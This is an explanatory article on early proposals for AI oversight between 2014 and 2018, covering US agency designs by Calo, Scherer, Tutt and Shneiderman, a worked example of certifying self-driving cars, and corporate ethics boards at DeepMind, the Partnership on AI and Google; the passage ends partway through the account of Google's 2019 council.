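# Early proposals for AI oversight (2014 to 2018) and what became of them by 2026

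## Background: AI oversight in 2014

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking what AI systems do and holding the people who build and use them responsible for the results. Governments do this through laws and agencies, courts do it when injured people sue, and companies and professional bodies write rules for themselves. In 2014, almost none of this work was explicitly about AI. Over the next four years, lawyers, researchers, companies and parliaments proposed ways to change that, including new agencies, licences, ethics boards, bans and pauses.

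Early proposals for AI oversight responded to worries about machine learning, in which engineers give a program data and a goal and the program works out its own method. Even the engineers often cannot predict or explain what the program will do. Investment in AI was growing fast. Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer, wrote in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) that Google paid $500 million for the British AI company DeepMind in January 2014. That October Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, suggested that AI might need national and even international regulation, an unusual position for a technology executive.

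### Who was in charge

The authority that oversaw an AI system depended on the product that contained it. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulated cars, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) aircraft and drones, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drugs and medical devices, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) financial markets.

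NHTSA, the FAA and the FDA had very different powers, so how closely a piece of software was examined before sale depended on the product it was in. *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (National Research Council, 2012) compares the three agencies. Carmakers did not need NHTSA's approval to develop and build a new model. They had to meet its safety standards, and the agency tested some vehicles at random and investigated complaints once the cars were on the road. Aircraft manufacturers had to apply to the FAA at the planning stage and could not enter the next phase of development until it had approved their safety plans. Makers of the riskiest medical devices, such as pacemakers, needed FDA approval before they could sell them.

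None of these agencies was dedicated to AI, and few of their staff understood it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, described the consequences in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (Brookings, 2014) and called the overall effort "hopelessly piecemeal". The SEC had studied high-speed trading programs for years but seemed no closer to a solution than just after the "flash crash" of 2010, when the market lost a significant part of its value in minutes. FAA officials at first avoided the privacy questions that drones raised because the agency's expertise was in safety. The FDA approved robotic surgery by analogy with keyhole surgery, and some critics thought it had moved too quickly. Nevada passed the first state law on driverless cars in 2011, but its definition was so broad that it would have covered cars already on sale with automatic crash-avoidance braking.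 The legislature had to repeal and replace it.

Software outside these sectors had no dedicated regulator. If an employer used a program to rank job applicants, discrimination law applied to the employer, and the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, could act against a seller who lied about the program. A rejected applicant could sue. But Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice, argued in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) that the applicant might find it nearly impossible to trace the rejection to a fault in the program, since the cause could be a programmer's error, skewed training data or chance. No central body decided how much testing a learning program needed before release. European law came slightly closer to overseeing such programs. A 1995 data protection directive, though concerned with personal data rather than AI, gave people a limited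 right to refuse decisions that a computer made alone.

Scherer called all this a "regulatory vacuum", which is a fair description for AI as a category. Apart from a few state laws on driverless cars and drones, hardly any legislation addressed AI, and almost no court had decided who should pay when an AI system causes harm. But the phrase goes too far for AI inside regulated products, because existing law on cars or pacemakers applied whether or not anyone had AI in mind. The more serious problem for the agencies was that they had too few people who could examine software.

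### Toyota's software

In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the United States because accelerator pedals could stick or catch on floor mats. Some experts suspected the electronics that had replaced the mechanical link between pedal and throttle. Congress asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate, and in March 2010 NHTSA turned to NASA for engineers with the necessary expertise. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the NASA engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of code and, with NHTSA's own engineers, bombarded cars with electromagnetic radiation. In February 2011 the transportation secretary announced that the unintended high-speed acceleration had no electronic cause. Calo opened his case for a robotics commission with this episode.

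NASA's own report to NHTSA was more guarded. The engineers had found that a pair of precisely matched faults in the pedal sensors, or a software failure that the backup processor missed, might in theory open the throttle without leaving an error code. They found no evidence that either had caused the incidents drivers described. They thought the electronics were an unlikely cause, but wrote that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur".

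A National Research Council committee thought NHTSA was right to close the case, but found it "troubling" that the agency could not answer the questions convincingly without NASA, especially since electronic throttles were simple compared with what carmakers were developing. NHTSA had an annual budget of about $33 million for vehicle safety research and did no significant research on software design or validation. Its accelerator standard dated from 1972, when throttles used cables and springs. The agency proposed an update for electronic throttles in 2002 and withdrew it in 2004. NHTSA was still examining whether vehicle electronics needed safety standards in October 2014, when it published its *Request for Comment on Automotive Electronic Control Systems Safety and Security*.

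In October 2013 an Oklahoma City jury found that electronic defects had made a 2005 Camry accelerate out of control, in a crash that killed a passenger, and ordered Toyota to pay $3 million in compensation. The Los Angeles Times reported that it was the first jury to accept that argument (*Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case*, 2013). NASA had concentrated its analysis on the same model and year. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because NASA's engineers were looking for a fault they could demonstrate and link to drivers' reports, while the jury had to decide what had most probably happened in one crash. The verdict came six years after the accident and did not settle the question for owners of other cars.

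### The tools, and what happens when a company refuses

Proposals for AI oversight use a small number of legal tools. Several of these tools look similar as written but have different effects when a company refuses to cooperate.

Advice is the weakest form of oversight. An expert body can study a technology, brief legislators and warn other agencies, but a company that disagrees can carry on as before.

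A standard is a written description of how a product should perform or how its maker should build it. NHTSA's accelerator standard, for example, requires the engine of an ordinary car to return to idle within about a second after the driver lifts a foot from the pedal, but lets the manufacturer decide how to achieve this. A statute makes that standard binding, so NHTSA can order a recall when a car does not meet it. An industry association's standard is not binding by itself, though a regulator can indirectly pressure companies to follow it. The FAA only advises aircraft makers to follow the industry's standard for safety-critical software, but it makes getting any alternative approved so demanding that almost all of them follow the standard.

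Certification is a finding that a product meets a standard. A company that refuses voluntary certification loses only its benefits, such as a label customers trust or some protection in court, but it cannot sell a product without certification the law requires. European product law has its own version, called conformity assessment, in which someone, often the manufacturer, checks a product against legal requirements before sale.

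Licensing goes further and requires a person or company to get official permission before building or releasing certain systems. Under premarket approval, nobody may sell a product until an authority has judged it acceptable. Both put the burden of proof on the company, since the authority can withhold its consent and a firm that goes ahead anyway breaks the law. NHTSA is in a much weaker position. According to the National Research Council, to establish a safety defect it must prove both that substantial numbers of failures have happened or are likely and that they pose an unreasonable risk. It can fine a company that hides a defect, as it fined Toyota twice in 2010, but the legal maximum was then $16.375 million per fine. Prior approval, however, takes a lot of administration. The FAA keeps certification staff in more than two dozen offices to issue a handful of certificates for new aircraft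 types each year.

Courts impose liability after harm has occurred. A person suing for negligence must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, whereas strict liability makes the company pay for harm its product caused even if it was careful. The choice between these rules can decide whether a business is worth running. A company cannot opt out of liability, because courts can enforce judgments against its property. Lawsuits also force companies to hand over internal documents that a regulator may never see. Scherer nonetheless doubted that courts could manage AI alone, because they must wait for someone to get hurt and lawyers choose cases for the likely payout, which is a poor guide to danger. Tutt added that others can copy, modify and reuse a program in ways its original author never imagined, so courts may struggle to determine who was at fault.

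Soft law means principles, codes and guidance that set expectations but that no one can enforce in court. Huddleston (2023) counts agency workshops, voluntary best practices and negotiations among interested parties as soft law. It notes that these methods have helped technologies that outdated rules might have derailed, but that critics worry the methods could be abused. When a company ignores soft law, an authority can embarrass it or threaten stricter measures. Soft law is attractive because it is faster than a binding federal rule, which has to pass through a regulatory analysis, White House review and public comment. By the time such a rule takes effect, as Scherer observed, the product may already have hurt people or gone out of use.

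A moratorium is a halt to an activity for a fixed time or until a condition is met. A company or laboratory that breaks a voluntary moratorium risks little beyond its reputation, while one that breaks a moratorium imposed by a legislature faces whatever penalty the statute sets.

All of these tools work only if the authority can find the activity. Scherer thought AI was harder to find than earlier hazards, because a nuclear plant or a chemical works is large and stays in one place, whereas strangers in several countries can write a program together from their homes. He still thought regulation was feasible, because he expected the most significant advances to come from large companies that regulators could easily identify.

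### Four borrowed models

Few proposers started from nothing. Four institutions or episodes from other fields come up again and again in their arguments.

One analogy for AI oversight is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which dates from 1957. Its inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council but cannot punish one itself. Scherer's point about visibility is especially relevant to this analogy, because the inspectors have a scarce physical material to measure.

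Asilomar, a conference centre in California, is shorthand for scientists restraining themselves. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, although no law required the delay. At Asilomar in February 1975, researchers agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions.

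The standard example of premarket approval is the FDA's review of new drugs. A company may not sell a new drug until the agency has reviewed evidence that it is safe and effective. Tutt thought the comparison fit because drug developers, like AI developers, often cannot predict their product's side effects.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents, publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it cannot make anyone adopt them.

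### The proposals and the four verdicts

The main families of early proposals, and the people and bodies behind them, were these:

| Proposal | Early dates | Proposers |
|---|---|---|
| A US agency for AI, robots or algorithms | 2014–2017 | Ryan Calo, Matthew Scherer, Andrew Tutt, and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman |
| Company ethics boards | 2014 | The founders of DeepMind |
| Statements of principle | 2015–2018 | The Future of Life Institute (a US non-profit), the engineering association IEEE, Google and other companies |
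| Impact assessments (written studies of whom a system may harm), audits, a right to an explanation | 2016–2018 | Researchers at Oxford and at the AI Now Institute in New York |
| National advisory bodies | 2016 | A committee of the British House of Commons |
| European legislation on robots | 2017 | The European Parliament |
| An international AI body | 2017–2018 | The psychologist Gary Marcus; the governments of Canada and France |
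| A ban on autonomous weapons | From 2013 | The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations |
| Licensing and premarket approval | 2017 | Andrew Tutt |
| A pause in AI research | 2015 | Writers on catastrophic risk from AI |

Whether any of these proposals led to anything depends on who must do what, and what happens if they do not. A proposal counts as adopted if, as of December 2026, it is in force in roughly its original form and someone has a duty to carry it out. It counts as transformed if it is in force with a different target, legal force or institution in charge. It counts as abandoned if the authorities rejected it, its backers withdrew it, or nobody able to enact it still pursues it. It counts as revived if officials or legislators took it up again after years of inactivity and have not yet settled it.

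Under this test, a company that publishes a principle of fairness has stated an aim, but the principle is not oversight unless someone has to meet it and there are consequences when the company falls short. If a legislature later writes the same idea into a statute with a fine attached, the proposal counts as transformed, provided that the statute came from it. A citation in a committee report or a drafter's own account can establish that link. Resemblance alone cannot, because legislators who face similar problems often choose similar tools. For example, a body that tests AI models may owe more to the long history of drug regulation than to a law review article from 2016.

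## 2014–2017: Four designs for an American AI agency

Between 2014 and 2017, three lawyers and a computer scientist each proposed a new federal body to oversee AI in the United States. Ryan Calo wanted a small commission of experts to advise other agencies. Matthew Scherer wanted an agency that certified AI systems, with heavier liability for companies that sold uncertified ones. Andrew Tutt wanted an agency that could keep dangerous software off the market. Ben Shneiderman wanted a safety board to review plans, monitor systems in use and investigate failures. All four wanted independent experts to examine software on the public's behalf, but they disagreed about how much power those experts should have.

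### Calo's commission of advisers

Calo expected the problem NHTSA had with Toyota's software to recur, because robots of all kinds raise similar difficulties. They act physically on the world, so a fault can injure someone. They often behave in useful ways that their operators did not anticipate, which makes it hard to apply laws that assign blame based on what a person intended or could foresee. People also react to robots as social beings, and Calo cited reports of soldiers who risked their lives to save one. An official who understands drones therefore knows something useful about driverless cars, but in 2014 the people working on the two hardly spoke to each other.

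The Federal Robotics Commission in Calo's Brookings paper of September 2014 would start with a handful of engineers and computer scientists, working beside experts in law and policy. Calo gave it six tasks:

- fund basic research in robotics
- attract skilled technologists who would not otherwise work for the government
- advise other federal agencies, such as the Department of Transportation on driverless cars and the SEC on high-speed trading
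- advise federal, state and local lawmakers
- bring together companies, officials, academics and non-profit groups from the United States and abroad
- file briefs in court cases that turn on complicated software and hardware

He gave the example of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the airwaves and needed such advice on "cognitive radios." It had spent ten years considering these radios, which choose their own frequency and could borrow emergency channels when those are idle. Some engineers claimed they could prevent interference, but existing users of the airwaves, such as the Navy, could answer that the risk was still too high. The commission had no neutral expert to tell it who was right.

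The commission would not write rules about robots or punish anyone, at least at first. Calo thought it would be a serious mistake to put such a young technology under a general enforcement regime. He had argued elsewhere for protecting makers of open robotics platforms from lawsuits over what their users did. But he wanted "the kernel of an agency" that could regulate in earnest if robots became as important as cars or broadcasting.

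Calo conceded that existing bodies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the White House science office, could house the same expertise. He objected that each had a narrower job, such as setting standards or informing Congress, and would be an odd choice to advise everyone from judges to state legislators. That is a fairly weak argument for a new institution, and Calo called his conclusion tentative.

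### Scherer's certificates

Scherer posted his proposal in May 2015 and published it in 2016. In his abstract, he called it an "indirect" form of regulation, because the pressure on companies would come from lawsuits. Congress would pass an Artificial Intelligence Development Act and set up an agency, where a board of governors would make policy and a staff of AI specialists would decide which systems to certify.

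A company that wanted a certificate would test its system under the agency's rules, then hand over the complete source code, the test results and any other safety information. The agency's staff would run their own tests and assess the risk of physical harm, whether the system's goals matched human interests, and whether people could keep control of it. They could limit a certificate to certain settings and use a faster procedure for new versions or for a system that moved from cars to aircraft.

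Companies could sell AI without a certificate, but they would face much greater legal risk. Someone hurt by a certified system would have to prove negligence, but if the system had no certificate, everyone from its designer to its operator would be strictly liable. The victim could collect the full damages from any one of them, and that company would then have to recover the others' shares. Scherer expected this to make distributors and operators check the safety of uncertified products before selling or using them.

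Under the proposal, a victim who had won in court could claim unpaid damages from a fund run by the agency if every company behind the certified system was insolvent. If a victim proved negligence in a certified design, the agency would have to publish a report like those on plane crashes. A company that modified a certified system could lose its protection, and a judge would hold a hearing before trial to find the point at which the product had stopped matching the version the agency approved. Programs already on sale a year before the bill became law would be presumed exempt.

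Scherer preferred specialists to juries for judging safety, because in court each side picks its own expert and jurors may not be able to tell whether one is a crank. He did not want the specialists to be able to ban products, because he feared that power would stifle innovation, but he accepted that AI might need approval before sale, as drugs do, if it posed a catastrophic risk.

### Tutt's FDA for algorithms

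Tutt did want that power. His agency would begin by sorting programs according to how hard they are to predict and explain:

| Type | Nickname | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White box | Follows a fixed set of instructions |
| 1 | Grey box | Not fully fixed, but easy to predict and explain |
| 2 | Black box | Difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | Can pass a Turing test, meaning that it matches or exceeds human intelligence |
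| 4 | Singularity | Can improve itself repeatedly |

Tutt expected the vast majority of programs to face no federal scrutiny. But his sample scale mainly measures how well people understand a program, so a film recommender and a surgical robot could both be type 2, even though Tutt saw little danger in a bad film recommendation. The agency would have to judge potential harm separately, including harm from misuse, and he offered no scale for that.

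The agency could then set several kinds of standard. Performance standards would state what a program had to achieve. A hiring program, for example, would have to show with 95% confidence that its favoured applicants did not underrepresent any legally protected group by more than 20%. A trading program would have to predict how much its returns would vary, and its owner would have to report the figure to investors. Design standards would encourage companies to build programs that people could explain. Liability standards would divide responsibility among those who wrote, distributed, installed and used a program.

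Tutt also described disclosure rules that differed in how much a company had to reveal, to whom and how soon. The mildest would let outside organisations certify a program's code or training data without publishing it. A stronger rule would make the company describe in general terms how the program worked and what errors it was likely to make, much as companies already describe their business to investors. Under the strictest, the agency could override state laws on trade secrets and order a company to publish technical details.

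Tutt proposed premarket approval for the most complex and critical programs. The company would have to satisfy the agency that its program was safe and effective for its intended use, and the agency could limit approval to certain uses. Anyone who sold an unapproved program, or used an approved one for a purpose the agency had not permitted, could face legal penalties. The agency would have final authority over the safety of algorithms in every product, including cars and aircraft.

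Tutt modeled his agency's structure on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had a single director whom the president could not remove at will. A federal appeals court had ruled in 2016 that this arrangement was unconstitutional, and Tutt accepted that his agency might need a group of commissioners instead.

### Shneiderman's safety board

Shneiderman, a University of Maryland computer scientist known for designing user interfaces, called for independent oversight of algorithms in a November 2016 opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He then developed the idea in a lecture in London. *Algorithmic Accountability* (Shneiderman, 2017) paired three kinds of oversight with institutions that already did something similar. Planning and zoning boards examine projects before construction, the Federal Reserve continuously monitors banks, and the National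 Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents.

In a 2017 Science Friday radio interview, *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?*, Shneiderman explained the first of these with the example of a house. A zoning board approves the plans, and an inspector checks the building before anyone moves in. He wanted similar reviews for widely used algorithms that could do serious damage, but thought each industry would need a decade or more to develop the rules. According to Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars, banks, and drugs*, his proposed board would also make the workings of important programs public.

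Shneiderman had thought most about investigations. He wanted his board to look for the probable cause of a failure, as the NTSB (2019) said it does after accidents. The board might have the power to demand documents and testimony, and would publish its findings so that others could criticise them. He pointed out that aircraft carry flight recorders, but no standard required algorithms to keep a comparable log, and investigators lacked tools for searching a log a billion lines long.

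Shneiderman left open whether anyone would have to follow the board's recommendations. That would determine whether it was a regulator, like a planning board that can refuse permission, or only an investigator, like the NTSB. He told Science Friday that investigation alone would be worthwhile. He also wanted to end software contracts that free developers from responsibility for failures. He thought computers were no more intelligent than a wooden pencil, and that responsibility always lay with the people who made, sold or operated them.

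### One self-driving system under four designs

Tutt's sample standard for self-driving cars makes it possible to compare the designs. It required 95% confidence that there would be fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents involving the system and fewer than 80 injuries per 100 million vehicle miles. Tutt took the figures from 2012 death and injury rates on American roads. The limit on fatal accidents is slightly lenient because it uses a rate of deaths, and one accident can kill several people.

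Suppose a company's cars drive 100 million miles in tests and have one fatal accident. The observed rate of 1.0 is below 1.13, but the system fails. Fatal accidents are so rare that a much more dangerous system could have had the same record by luck. If the accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, a system with a true rate of 4.7 per 100 million miles would have one or none in that distance about 5% of the time, so the company can rule out only rates above 4.7 with 95% confidence.

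To pass, the cars would need to cover about 265 million miles without a fatal accident, because a system with a rate of 1.13 would do that only 5% of the time (e^(−1.13 × 2.65) ≈ 0.05). With one fatal accident, they would need about 420 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 years to cover 265 million miles. A system 20% safer than the standard would need nearly 13 billion miles to have an 80% chance of passing. Injuries are about 70 times as common as fatal accidents at the standard's rate, so they are far easier to test for. Tutt left the agency and the company to work out the studies between them. Given the distances required, they would have to rely heavily on simulations, test tracks or a limited release.

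Calo, Scherer and Shneiderman proposed no accident rate of their own. If their agencies had used Tutt's, the failed test would have had these consequences:

| Design | Who acts, and when | What the failed test costs the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Calo | The commission advises NHTSA or state lawmakers at any stage | Nothing, unless one of them acts on the advice |
| Scherer | The agency reviews an application before sale; courts act after a crash | Its certificate. It can still sell, but under strict liability |
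| Tutt | The agency reviews the evidence before sale | The right to sell, or to sell for some uses |
| Shneiderman | The board reviews plans before release, monitors the cars in use and investigates crashes | A critical public report, and perhaps more if the board can enforce its advice |

Calo's commission could still tell NHTSA about new kinds of accident, which the accident rate doesn't show. He expected driverless cars to have far fewer accidents than people, but also some that a human driver would avoid. For example, a driverless car might not know to hit a shopping cart instead of a stroller. Calo thought a single headline about such a crash could end autonomous driving in the United States, even if the cars were much safer on average.

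Under Scherer's plan, a company without a certificate pays according to how much harm its AI causes. Suppose the uncertified cars drive a billion miles in a year and cause ten deaths, with damages of $3 million for each. The company pays $30 million, or three cents a mile. If it had a certificate and the families could prove negligence in only two of the ten cases, it would pay $6 million. The difference is 2.4 cents a mile before counting injuries, and a large carmaker might well pay it. A small taxi company might not, since any victim could sue it for the full amount.

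Scherer's testing rules fit cars badly. To keep dangerous systems contained, he suggested that the agency might exempt tests from strict liability only in closed environments, and might deny the exemption to robots that can move physical objects. Tests on public roads would probably not qualify, so a carmaker would have to collect its evidence in simulation or accept strict liability for accidents during road tests.

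Tutt's agency could approve the car's software for some uses instead of approving it everywhere or banning it. For example, it could approve the software only as cruise control for motorways, and penalise the company for selling it as a driver for city streets. The company would earn some money while it gathered more miles, though only on roads where the agency already trusted the car.

Shneiderman's board would learn the most after the fatal accident. Its investigators could find out whether the sensors had missed an obstacle or the software had misjudged it, which a count of accidents cannot show. For cars, however, the government already had much of this ability. GeekWire reported that the NTSB examined Tesla's self-driving software after a driver died in a 2016 collision. A new board would have added more in areas such as hiring or lending, where nobody investigated failures this way.

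### Musk's calls for a regulator

Elon Musk brought the idea of an AI regulator to a much larger audience than the law reviews could. When he first suggested regulation, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, he said AI was probably the biggest threat to humanity's existence. In July 2017 he told a meeting of the National Governors Association in Rhode Island that AI was a rare case in which governments should regulate before anything went wrong, because by the time they reacted it would be too late.

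Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, asked how anyone could write rules before knowing what they were dealing with. Musk answered that a regulator should learn as much as possible about the technology before making rules. He did not offer a design, but in practice this would have looked rather like Calo's commission growing into an enforcement agency. Musk wanted a regulator because he feared a catastrophe, whereas Calo worried about agencies mishandling drones and surgical robots.

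### Why officials declined

Two reports in the autumn of 2016 set out the case against a single regulator. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford University project, published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in September. Its panel of 17 experts thought attempts to regulate AI in general would be misguided because AI had no clear definition and its risks differed greatly between fields such as medicine and transport. They expected individual industries to need their own rules over time.

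The Obama White House reached a similar conclusion in October, in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Officials had asked for public comments, and most people who discussed regulation opposed broad new rules. The officials recommended first checking whether the law already covering a product dealt adequately with the added risk from AI. If it did not, the agency in charge could adapt it. They also wanted agencies to account for the risks that AI reduced, such as driver error, and to avoid raising the cost of useful products without good reason.

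Neither group thought the existing agencies knew enough. The Stanford panel warned that officials without technical knowledge might block a promising product or simply believe the company selling it, and urged every level of government to acquire more expertise. The White House told agencies to bring senior technical experts into their decisions on regulation. Calo, who was a member of the Stanford panel, had already made the same diagnosis, but neither group backed the commission he proposed. The designs for more powerful agencies received less consideration. Shneiderman's article and the published version of Tutt's appeared only after both reports.

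Existing agencies could also regulate strictly. NHTSA issued guidance on self-driving cars in September 2016, and Tutt noted reports that it might ask Congress for the power to approve the technology before it went on the road. For cars, that power would have come close to what Tutt proposed, without a new agency.

Tutt's best argument against the sector-by-sector approach was that the same learning program might one day drive a car and fly a plane. Two agencies could then treat it differently, without learning from each other's mistakes. He also borrowed a point from Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren's case for a consumer finance agency. They found that bank regulators had the authority to protect consumers but little interest in doing so, while the Federal Trade Commission wanted to protect them but lacked the authority. Tutt expected the same mismatch in the regulation of algorithms.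 Still, his own sample standards support the Stanford panel's position better than his. An accident rate, a measure of financial risk and a test for hiring discrimination have little in common, and the people best placed to set each threshold already worked for other agencies.

### The definition problem

Scherer agreed with the panel that nobody had a usable definition of AI. The leading textbook gave eight definitions. If AI means a machine that pursues goals, a simple stamping machine might count, because anyone can state its goal. If it means a machine that acts rationally, the law would cover harmless chess programs and could miss a dangerous system that behaved erratically. People also tend to stop calling something AI once it works. For his article, Scherer defined AI as machines that do tasks that would require intelligence in a human, and he admitted that this was circular.

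His solution was to let the agency write a definition, review it periodically and submit it to Congress for approval, because the definition would determine the extent of the agency's power. Tutt avoided the word "intelligence" where he could and proposed regulating algorithms, whether or not they were part of a robot. He therefore didn't have to define intelligence, but because almost all software consists of algorithms, the agency would need its scale to exclude most of them.

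The novelist Cory Doctorow could not think of a legal principle that would apply to robots and not equally to computers. Calo replied in his Brookings paper that the law already treats physical harm differently. If a word processor crashes and destroys a document, the owner generally cannot sue the software's maker, but the rule that blocks such a claim does not apply when a glitch injures someone. He added that even if robots were only computers, the government would still need people who understood them.

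The objection is more serious for an agency with more power. An advisory agency can help with a borderline case without deciding whether it counts as a robot. Under Scherer's plan, that decision could determine who pays for an injury, and under Tutt's, whether a product is legal.

### Capture and timing

Critics of new agencies often worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Calo accepted the danger but thought it applied to agencies generally and had little to do with robots. Tutt replied that companies could capture state legislatures just as easily. He admitted that giving one agency broad power increased the risk, but thought the likely alternative was incoherence and inaction. He also quoted the argument that two agencies with shared responsibility are harder to capture than one, which is in tension with his wish to give a single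 agency ultimate authority.

Shneiderman's proposal, modeled on the NTSB, was more practical. Congress made the NTSB independent and funded it separately because it often has to investigate the work of other agencies, and its reports are public. Scherer also wanted an independent board, but his agency would have hired specialists with academic or industry experience. Large companies were already poaching researchers, so many of the agency's staff would probably have come from the companies whose products they judged, a problem Scherer's proposal did not address.

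Officials and companies also feared that early rules would stop a technology from developing before anyone understood it. Calo sympathised, which is partly why he wanted the agency to advise but not enforce. But he denied that regulation always slows innovation, and pointed out that Google had lobbied Nevada to regulate driverless cars, presumably because it wanted to be sure they were legal. Scherer addressed the fear by proposing that companies could sell uncertified systems but would have to pay for any damage.

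Tutt thought the technology was moving so fast that it would go from "too soon" to regulate to "too late" almost at once. He relied mainly on the history of the FDA. In 1937 a company sold an untested medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, killing more than a hundred people, many of them children. The next year Congress passed a law letting the FDA review drugs before sale. Congress tightened the rules on testing after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children worldwide in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Tutt wanted Congress to act on algorithms before a similar disaster.

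The FDA's history also suggests why Congress did not act. By Tutt's account, lawmakers expanded the agency's powers after people had died and the cause was clear. The most prominent possible parallel in 2016 was the fatal Tesla crash, but Tutt acknowledged that it was not certain the software had failed. Chemists could also identify the poison in the medicine, an advantage that an algorithm agency would have lacked.

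### The position in 2018

Donald Trump's administration, which took office in January 2017, was less interested in new regulation than its predecessor. At a White House meeting with companies in May 2018, its technology adviser Michael Kratsios promised to leave researchers as free as possible to develop their inventions. Senator Maria Cantwell and Representative John Delaney introduced a bill in December 2017 that would have set up only an advisory committee on AI, and it did not pass. Members of Congress returned to the idea of approval before release in the licensing bills of 2023 and later.

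The idea still had supporters outside government. In *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, New and Castro (2018) listed an independent commission to regulate algorithms among the policies people were demanding that May. Shneiderman kept asking for his board, most recently in *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?* (Shneiderman, 2023), an article for The Hill that opens with the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners.

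At the end of 2018, the United States had no agency like any of the four designs. In March of that year, an Uber self-driving test car had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB investigated the crash, as it would have a serious accident with a human driver. NHTSA still had no power to approve self-driving software before a company put it on the road.

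## 2014–2019: Company ethics boards, and the outside evaluators that followed

Companies could set up ethics boards without the act of Congress that a new federal agency required. DeepMind's founders asked for one when Google bought their company in January 2014. In 2019, Google set up a different kind of board that lasted nine days.

### DeepMind's board

Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. They wanted Google's money and computing power but did not want Google to have sole control of AGI. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article for 1843 magazine, revealed that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before Google bought DeepMind. Under the agreement, an Ethics Board would control DeepMind's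 core AGI technology, whenever the company created it. One person familiar with the deal said the contract gave DeepMind solid legal grounds to keep control of that technology.

Neither company published the board's membership. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on it. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and that Musk took part. Four months after the meeting, he helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor. DeepMind would not answer Hodson's detailed questions about the contract, so the account of the board's powers depends on anonymous sources.

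Even if the sources were right, the board had no say over the software DeepMind was already putting into hospitals. Suleyman said in 2017 that the board dealt with AGI, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*, which described AGI as a problem with a 10-to-30-year outlook. The other ethics group was a new research unit on the social effects of AI.

DeepMind's health division, which was building an app to warn doctors when a patient's condition worsened, had a much more open body, its own Independent Review Panel. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) listed its nine members in a public annual report, and they owed the company no duty of confidentiality. But one of them, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017. According to Hodson's sources, he feared the panel was window-dressing, and Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for powers like those of a company's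 non-executive directors. DeepMind said it did not recall this. Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, thought its freedom to speak openly made it more radical than Bracken had expected.

In November 2018 Google took over DeepMind's health division, although Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts or services. The partner hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind said no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent. The panel could criticise the takeover but had no power to stop it.

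DeepMind's leaders also spent several years negotiating with Google for an independent legal structure. Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarised. A news story republished by Techyes said that a council mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. The founders' plan for a board that could keep AGI out of Google's sole control had failed, and no decision by the board ever became public.

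### The Partnership on AI

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit to study AI's effects and recommend good practice. Apple joined in January 2017. Charities, universities and campaign groups also joined, and people from outside the companies took half the board seats.

Members endorsed a list of general tenets and could join working groups. The partnership could not inspect a member's systems, order changes or fine anyone. In 2019, for example, it published a report arguing that courts should not rely on existing risk-scoring software to decide whom to keep in jail, but no court or software company had to act on it. In 2017, Quartz had complained that the partnership had done little since May of that year except retweet its board members. That was harsh on an organisation barely a year old, though later departures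 suggest it had problems beyond a slow start.

The Chinese company Baidu joined the partnership in 2018 and left in 2020. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020 because it had seen no sign that membership changed how the companies behaved. The partnership went on to issue voluntary guidance, in 2021 on publishing risky research and in 2023 on releasing large AI models.

### Google's council, 26 March to 4 April 2019

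Google published its own AI principles in June 2018, including a promise not to build AI weapons, after thousands of employees protested against its work on military drone imaging. The next spring it recruited outsiders to advise on difficult cases under the principles, such as facial recognition. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) introduced the eight members on 26 March, including computer scientists, a philosopher and a former diplomat. Google planned to hold four meetings that year, starting in April, and to publish a summary of the discussions.

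Two appointments were immediately controversial. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed legal protections for gay and transgender people and took a hard line on immigration. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company that worked for the defence industry.

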